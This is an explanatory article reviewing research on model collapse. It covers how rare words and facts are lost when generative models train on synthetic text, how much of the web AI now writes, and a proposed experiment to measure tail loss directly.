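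Real loops may involve several models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the stability condition to models that train on one another's output, and finds that this exchange makes the models more alike. For example, suppose that two models each train half on their own real data and half on the other's output, and that a rare item appears only in the first model's real data, with probability p. In the long run, the first model produces the item with probability 2p/3, less often than it appears in that model's real data, and the second produces it with probability p/3, even though its own real data never contained it.

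### Mixing in real data and buying the missing tail

As described earlier, once the training set is large enough, a constant share π of real data lets the memorising learner improve again as if the real samples were the only ones. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the error then follows

$$E \asymp (\pi T)^{-(1-1/\beta)}.$$

With β = 3/2 and 2% real data, that error is about 3.7 times the error of an equally large, entirely real dataset.

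Before that point, the synthetic data can be useful. Suppose the synthetic source produces only the 1,000 most common items. With 1,000 real samples alone, the learner's error is 9.4%. Adding 99,000 synthetic samples reduces it to about 2.6%, because they include common items that the small real dataset missed. The error stays above roughly 2.4% unless the real dataset also grows, because the synthetic data lacks the tail. In this theory, synthetic samples never do harm, since every item has one correct answer and the generator always gives it.

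A developer could instead collect real data only for the items that the generator omits. If the generator cuts off at rank k and the purchased data cover every item from rank N onwards, the items between k and N are still missing. Their combined probability is proportional to

$$k^{-(\beta-1)} - N^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

Dohmatob and colleagues prove that error again falls at the original rate if N/k approaches 1, as it does when N = k + √k. If N/k approaches a number greater than 1, the error floor stays proportional to $k^{-(\beta-1)}$. They call data from that deep in the tail "worthless".

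That description holds for the scaling law, which ignores constant factors, but is too strong for a practical case. With β = 3/2, k = 1,000 and enough purchased samples, the floor changes as follows:

| Purchased data start at rank | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| No purchase | 2.4% |
| 1,032 | 0.04% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% |

Starting at rank 2,000 leaves a gap but still removes 71% of the missing probability. Starting at rank 100,000 hardly reduces average error, but it restores all the rarest items, which may be the ones the developer wants. Because the theorem measures purchases by average error, it understates their value as a remedy for tail loss. Locating the cutoff is the harder practical problem, since a neural model has no visible ranked list of items.

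The recovery theorem does not fully carry over to ordinary text. *Context Collapse* (2026), from the same research group, reports a much less favourable theorem, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. But average error can stop falling without a large loss of rare items. If a word is missing from 0.1% of a corpus and appears at its usual rate in the rest, its share falls by only 0.1%.

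### A fixed training budget

Under full accumulation, each model takes more computation to train than the last because the dataset keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version that keeps all the data in the pool but trains each model on a random subset of constant size. They ran it in five settings, including Gaussian fitting, fine-tuning of Google's Gemma 2 models and pretraining on TinyStories. Test loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

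The word-count calculation suggests why. Drawing a subset adds sampling noise to each model, but this at most doubles the variance that each synthetic batch adds to the pool, so the total stays bounded. A hard cutoff does more harm when the budget is fixed. If a pool of 100,000 words contains five original occurrences of "heron" and the generators never produce the word, a random subset of 1,000 words will miss all five about 95% of the time. A model trained on the full pool would see all five.

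Kazdan and colleagues also varied the number of real and synthetic examples used to fine-tune a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share of the dataset explained 34%. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding about a thousand synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always raised it, and a purely real dataset could give a lower loss than a mixture with ten times as many real examples. This pattern partly fits the mixing theory, in which synthetic data help only while real data are scarce. The harm at larger sizes would be expected with text, where imperfect synthetic examples change the distribution that the model learns.

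### Filtering with an outside verifier

A filter selects which generated examples enter the next training set. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* argues that retraining on synthetic data need not cause collapse if an external verifier, a human or a better model, supplies information that the generator lacks.

A filter's effect on tail loss depends on what information the verifier has. Suppose a model uses the word "heron" in 0.1% of passages, when the true rate is 0.5%. A verifier with access to the true rate can keep every passage with the word and a random fifth of the others, which brings the share back to about 0.5%. The developer must then generate about five times as much text as the filter keeps. A verifier that only checks whether each passage is correct would leave the share at 0.1%, because passages without the word are correct too. No filter can recover a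 word that the model never generates.

A verifier with incomplete information can make matters worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, published at ICML 2026, examines institutions such as hospitals and banks that cannot pool their data. Each one judges synthetic examples by their similarity to its own records. The theory represents this as an accumulation loop with a Gaussian model, in which the filter keeps a fixed share of each batch, choosing the outputs closest to a local target u*. Under the paper's assumptions, the mean moves to that target and the variance goes to zero:

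$$\mu_t \to u^*, \qquad \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_t) = O(t^{-\psi}), \quad \psi > 0.$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of the variances of all the variables. Without the filter, accumulation would have kept the expected variance close to its original value.

The exponent has the same origin as the decline of a suppressed word. Take one variable, and let the target coincide with the true mean, so that the filter has no error except its preference for central outputs. The ratio of the variance after filtering to the variance before it then plays the part of r:

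| Share of outputs kept | Variance of kept outputs, relative to the model's | Pool variance after 10 batches | After 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 46% | 20% |
| 50% | 14% | 15% | 2% |

Discarding only the most extreme tenth of the outputs more than halves the variance within ten batches, even though the original data stay in the pool. If each batch replaced the earlier data instead, the same filter would leave 1.4% of the variance in the tenth dataset. In the paper's simulation, with 200 selected samples per generation, variance fell quickly at first under both replacement and accumulation. Under accumulation, it then declined slowly, as the theorem predicts.

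A filter could also remove a separate rare cluster, which a Gaussian doesn't have. Suppose 2% of synthetic patient records describe a rare disease and a hospital's own records contain no cases of it. If the filter rejects the 10% of synthetic records least like the hospital's, it may reject every record of the disease, even if all of them are accurate. If it does, the disease disappears in one round under replacement, and its share falls as 1/k under accumulation. Sampling error alone would have left the average share at 2%.

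The paper proposes a shared reference as a remedy. Several institutions jointly compute an intermediate distribution based on the Wasserstein distance, without exchanging raw records, and each scores its synthetic data against this distribution. In the paper's experiments, selecting data by comparison with a local reference failed on skewed data, while the shared references reduced the loss of diversity. A shared reference lets a disease that appears in one hospital's records influence what the others keep, but it adds no protection for a disease missing from all of their records.

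## What is known about large models and the web text they train on

The largest language model in the recursive training experiments described so far had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers only fine-tuned it. Developers of large models train them from scratch on trillions of tokens, many of them from the public web, which now contains both human and AI-written text. How far the small studies apply to these models depends on the kind of failure and on how closely the experiments resemble actual training practice.

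### Eight definitions of collapse

For their position paper of March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 studies by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Losing rare items is enough to satisfy only some of them:

| What counts as collapse | Is the loss of rare items enough? |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data rises catastrophically | No, because rare items have little weight in the average |
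| Average error rises at all | Yes, if the test is precise enough to detect the rise |
| Average error grows without limit | Only if the items' probabilities keep falling towards zero |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | No |
| Error falls more slowly than expected as the dataset grows | Yes, if the training data permanently lack part of the tail |
| Clusters of real data disappear or merge | Only if the items form a cluster |
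| Real tail data disappear | Yes |
| Models generate things unlike any real data | No |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same curve shows collapse because they define collapse differently. In Alemohammad and colleagues' face experiments, the distance between real and generated pictures (FID) doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only growth without limit, so they read the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

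Papers published since the position paper still disagree on what collapse means. Xu and colleagues define it as the fitted parameters ending up at least some fixed distance from the true ones in almost every run, however large the sample. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* defines it as shrinking variance, and Xie and Hu define it as falling performance. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

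In "Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think", Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error when real and synthetic data accumulate. But they do expect some tail loss, writing that "Real tail data and modes will be lost". They call the loss of diversity a real issue that often harms subgroups most, and say that its extent and speed are unclear. To their knowledge, nobody had worked out how accumulation affects anything other than average error. Their main argument is against predictions that future models will become useless, and it leaves the question of tail loss largely open.

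### How practice differs from the experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues list five trends that a realistic experiment should follow: computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, synthetic data accumulate beside real data, and the share of real data falls. Replacing all earlier data with a model's outputs fits none of the last three, since existing web text remains available after a model is trained. They add that developers already hold large collections of human text from before AI writing became common.

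Those collections protect only old knowledge. For example, they contain nothing about a village festival first held in 2025, so whatever a model learns about it comes from a mix of human-written and model-generated text.

Corpus size is where their argument is weakest for rare items. For a frequency table with D draws per generation, they put the expected time until one outcome is left as proportional to D × H, where H is the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. The entropy term overstates the time when there are many outcomes. Population genetics gives approximately

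$$-2D\sum_i (1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i),$$

which matches the entropy formula for two outcomes and never exceeds 2D for any number of them. At this scale the correction hardly matters, because 2D is still two quadrillion generations.

A word's risk of disappearing in the next round of training depends on how often it occurs, not on the size of the corpus, so knowing when total collapse occurs doesn't tell us when rare words start to disappear.

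*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "trillions of models" figure depends on an amount of data that many languages and communities lack. The best reply to the figure builds on this point. A word that makes up one in ten million words of English would occur 100,000 times in a trillion words, and it would take about 290,000 generations for sampling error alone to give it an even chance of disappearing. An equally common word in a small language with only ten million words of text would occur once, and could vanish in the next generation. Total collapse is remote even for the small language, since it would take up to 20 million generations. The reply therefore works for the loss of rare words and phrases, but it doesn't support predictions of total collapse.

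Large models have so far had few generations in which tail loss could accumulate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a developer that trains a new model every year has had about four rounds in which its data could include much AI text. Under full replacement, four rounds of sampling would remove about 69% of the words that occurred once but hardly any of those that occurred 20 times.

Real-world use differs from the experiments in ways that can either narrow or broaden the output. Model-written text on the web comes mostly from assistants, which developers have usually trained to give answers people prefer, and which may use truncated decoding. This should narrow the output more than the faithful sampling in Le's experiment did. But users ask about particular people, places and problems, and edit what they get back. Someone who asks for a web page about an Elks Lodge in Florida gets text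 about the lodge, even if the model would rarely mention it unprompted. The human-written prompts in the OPT-125m loop had the same effect.

Better filtering, another of the five trends, does not necessarily help rare items. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used web dataset whose makers dropped every text containing any of some 400 "bad words". This removed much abuse, but also texts in which minority groups reclaim such words. Filters for AI text can also wrongly flag human text. When Myakala and colleagues tested theirs on repetitive human text such as legal documents, clinical notes and source code, a simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. Better calibration brought the false alarm rate close to its target, though only in small tests.

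Most published experiments on recursive training pass on the output of a single model, whereas the web contains text from many. Mixing text from several models preserves more rare content if the models omit different things. For example, if five models each have a 50% chance of lacking a rare item, the chance that all five lack it is about 3% when their gaps are independent. When their gaps are identical, the chance is 50%, the same as for one model.

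### How much of the web AI systems write

Replacement loops use 100% synthetic text. To find out how much web text is synthetic, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which developers take much of their training text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text a language model had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%), up from close to zero before 2022.

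Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. If a detector catches a proportion s of AI pages and wrongly flags a proportion a of human ones, a flagged share f implies a true share of

$$\theta = \frac{f - a}{s - a}.$$

For example, with s = 85%, a = 2% and f = 22%, the true share is 24%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimate the false-alarm rate from crawls made before 2022, when almost no page should contain AI text, and the rate of missed pages from benchmark texts of known origin. Both rates can vary with language, and the false-alarm rate can also vary with page length and the kind of website.

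A weak detector makes the correction unreliable. Binoculars, one of the detectors they tested, caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. At that detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 2%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by nearly eight points. They used Binoculars only for English and a second detector, Open Pangram, for the other languages.

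*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly classified all of the 200 human and 200 AI texts in a benchmark. These samples are small enough that a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would classify all 200 texts of one kind correctly about one time in twenty. Edited text and text from newer models may also be harder to recognise than benchmark examples. The narrow interval around 24% accounts for this only to the extent that the benchmarks do.

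The AI share varies widely across the web:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .edu and .gov domains | about 6% each |
| Most linked-to websites | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to websites | 27.5% |

The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards gives about 11% in January 2025 and just under 20% at the end of that year. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 30% for 2025, which looks too high by this measure. Surveys of new articles measure a different share, because old pages stay online. Visokay and colleagues describe an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025.

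What would such shares do to a rare word? Suppose that the AI share of the training text stays fixed, human writers keep using the word at its old rate, and each model's output contains it at a fraction r of its rate in the training text. The formula for fresh real data from the previous section then gives the share of its original frequency that the word keeps in the long run:

| AI share of training text | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 |
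|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | 86% | 76% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 77% | 40% | 25% |

At today's share of AI text, even a word that AI systems never use would keep three-quarters of its frequency. This loss is much smaller than in the replacement loops, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to them. The calculation is only a rough guide, because pages differ in length, developers discard and reweight many of them, and an AI-edited page may keep most of its author's rare words. The loss could also be larger for topics found mainly on small commercial sites, where AI text is most common. Human writers might also use a word less after reading text without it.

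### Pretraining with synthetic text

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of text. A 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral produced the synthetic text, either by rewriting web pages or by composing textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. The main experiments used 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic text:

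| Synthetic text | Alone | Mixed with ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in a clear, Wikipedia-like style | No better than web text | Best share about 30% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better than web text | Best share about 50% for small models and datasets, nearer 30% for larger ones |
| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | 33% helps after about 20 billion tokens; 67% does worse than web text alone |

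At large data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Text generated by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse.

Kang and colleagues take these results as evidence against earlier claims that even 1% synthetic text can cause collapse. The comparison is indirect, because the theories behind those claims assume that the real training data come from the same distribution as the test data. Here the real data were unfiltered web pages, while the test data were 15 English collections, most of them more carefully chosen. Training on cleaned-up rewrites of web pages can improve results on such a test even if the rewrites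 lose some content. The textbooks may have done badly partly because their style differs from the test material, not only because their range is narrow.

The finding most relevant to tail loss is that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower range of words than the web text. The web text had the widest coverage and the word frequencies closest to the test sets, but it did not give the lowest loss. Average performance therefore improved while the range of words shrank slightly. Kang and colleagues also found that tokens common in the test data but rare or absent in a training set, such as the Danish "hvor" and the Turkish "dön", caused high losses. Every dataset had such gaps, including the ordinary web text.

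Rewriting probably preserves more of the tail than writing from scratch. A model rewriting a complete human document can carry over its names and details, while a model writing a textbook from only a topic must supply them itself. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't track individual items. The experiment also covered only one round, and its longest runs used about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.

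Some developers already train on synthetic text deliberately. Kang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi models, which trained on textbook-style text, and Llama 4, which Meta says had a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data. Phi-4's developers report gains in reasoning but acknowledge weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts. These weaknesses could come from a loss of rare facts or from a dataset that contained fewer facts to begin with.

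#### A study of models up to 12 billion parameters

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, used larger models but only fine-tuned them. They trained four Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on five tasks for one to three rounds, using up to 50% synthetic examples. They conclude that up to 20% synthetic data is safe, that performance falls markedly from 30%, and that larger models tolerate more.

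The paper's numbers are too inconsistent to support precise thresholds. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with 30% synthetic data after one round, it reports an accuracy of 19.3% in three places and 23.8% in another, against a baseline of 24.1%. Its claim that a model's confidence becomes unreliable before its accuracy drops depends on the higher figure, because with the lower one, accuracy has already fallen by a fifth. The formula for the safe share gives about 16% for the largest model, but the figure in the text is 27%. The paper also describes Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, although their best-known experiment used a language model.

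None of the five tasks tracks rare items. The measured variety of answers fell from 0.72 to 0.58 over three rounds of the mathematics task, which at most suggests that outputs grew more alike. Until someone reproduces the study, the 20% threshold is a poor basis for deciding how much synthetic text to use.

### Similar answers without a loop

Having many different models write web text does little to prevent tail loss if they all favour the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to open-ended requests. It reports that the answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models.

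That average indicates that the models' styles partly overlap. The 50 answers would all come from one model if every model had its own separate style, and from about 22 of the 25 if the models were interchangeable.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalysed the claim and found weaknesses. The metaphors formed one dominant group and a heavy tail of less common ideas, rather than two clusters. The original study had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, which makes any two answers on one topic look alike. Of the pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the original similarity threshold. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The reanalysis does not settle whether the models are unusually alike, but it shows that their output still contained rare ideas.

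Whatever the degree of similarity, it need not come from training on AI text. Developers commonly train an assistant to earn high scores from a model of human preferences, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard form of this method, the best solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the earlier probability of answer y, r(y) its preference score and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the river metaphor starts out ten times as likely as a more unusual one, and that its score is higher by 2β. After training it is about 74 times as likely. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises that to about 470 times. All of this happens in one generation, even if the model has never seen a sentence written by AI.

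Overlapping web data could also make models alike. Researchers could isolate the effect of AI text in the training data by comparing models trained on crawls from before 2022 with models trained on recent crawls, sampling faithfully from both before any preference training. Comparing finished assistants would mix this effect with the other causes. The causes can also reinforce one another, because narrow output from current assistants becomes part of the training text for later models.

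### Small languages and marginalised groups

In the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues say that improbable events are often relevant to marginalised groups, so models must keep representing those events to make fair predictions. The paper's experiments do not test this. Jarvis and colleagues extend the idea, arguing that communities with little data or money will suffer first and most.

Jarvis and colleagues argue in part that synthetic text can more easily swamp a language with little human text, and that its speakers may not be able to afford to produce more. They cite an estimate that paying people to write a large model's training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. They also suggest that cheap AI writing could spread faster than human writing in poorer communities, which would give small languages a higher synthetic share. If speakers avoid using AI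 to write, their language shrinks as a share of the web, but if they use it to keep up, they may degrade their own training data.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the synthetic share of web pages without English is about half that of English-only pages. But the group without English combines German and Japanese with languages that have very little text, so the share could be high in some small languages without raising the average much.

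A language's structure may also affect tail loss. Turkish and Swahili build long words out of many parts, so a text contains many word forms that each occur only a few times. A training loop that counted whole words would lose more of these forms than it would in English. But language models usually split words into pieces and can reassemble forms they have rarely seen, which might offset the effect. Jarvis and colleagues list this as an open question.

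Their only new measurement is a preliminary test with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They measured the perplexity of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet, then added generated sentences and measured again. Indonesian and Albanian started with higher perplexity than English and French. All the distributions then moved towards lower perplexity and overlapped more, and Swedish and Polish changed the most.

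This is weak evidence of tail loss. OpenAI trained GPT-2 mainly on English, so its perplexity reflects how unfamiliar a language was to the model, not how rare it is in a multilingual corpus. Swedish and Polish both have large amounts of text online, so the pattern is not clearly limited to small languages. The test also doesn't identify any word or fact that disappeared. Jarvis and colleagues present the result only as support for their position.

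Whole languages are unlikely to vanish the way words do, because a person who writes in Albanian usually gets an answer in Albanian, so the choice of language is not left to random sampling. It is more plausible that common expressions, names and viewpoints will replace local ones within a language. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that prompting could counteract collapse between languages, and that enough real data might keep distributions stable.

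What is still missing is a loop in a small language that counts what its speakers would notice losing.

### What benchmark scores leave out

New models often score higher on standard tests than their predecessors, which is good evidence against a catastrophic decline but poor evidence about tails. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions concern rare facts, and a new model fails all 20 after its predecessor answered them correctly. If the new model also correctly answers 50 more of the other questions, its score still rises by three percentage points. Most tests would not reveal the loss, because their results don't show how often each answer occurred in the training data.

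Comparing a new model with an older one also does not isolate the effect of AI text in the training data. The new model may reproduce more rare facts because it is larger and was trained on more text, but still fewer than it would have without the AI text. Falling scores would be equally ambiguous, since a model can get worse at arithmetic or grammar without losing any rare facts.

### A direct test

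A direct test would track items of known rarity through several generations of pretraining. Researchers could start with 20 billion tokens of web text from before 2022 and insert 5,000 invented facts about made-up people and places. A thousand of these facts would appear once, another thousand five times, and the rest 20, 100 or 1,000 times. If each mention took 50 tokens, the insertions would make up about 0.3% of the corpus. Because the facts are invented, a model that lost them could not relearn them from other documents.

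Each model would train from random weights, then write a new corpus of the same size. The researchers would search it for the inserted facts and compare the number that survived with the word-count formula's prediction. With a thousand facts in each group, the standard error of the surviving share would be at most 1.6 percentage points. A shortfall in the first generation would show what one round of fitting loses. Training several models on the original text, each from different random weights, would show how much the results vary without training on model outputs.

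Six versions of the loop would cover most of the disputed assumptions:

- full replacement with faithful sampling
- full replacement with truncated decoding
- full replacement with a generator trained on human preferences
- accumulation of all earlier text
- one-quarter AI text and three-quarters fresh human text
- text from several different generators

Besides counting the facts in the generated text, the researchers should measure the probability the model assigns to each fact after a relevant prompt, and check whether every word of the fact passes the decoding cutoff. This would distinguish facts the model has lost from facts the decoding rule suppresses.

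Five generations of six loops require 30 models. Training them at a billion parameters each would take roughly 8,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, running at 40% of its top speed. That is less than a tenth of the computing time Kang and colleagues used, although generating the synthetic corpora might double the total. Models of this size may retain rare facts less well than the largest ones do, so the researchers would need to repeat at least some of the loops at two or three sizes to see whether the losses shrink as models grow.
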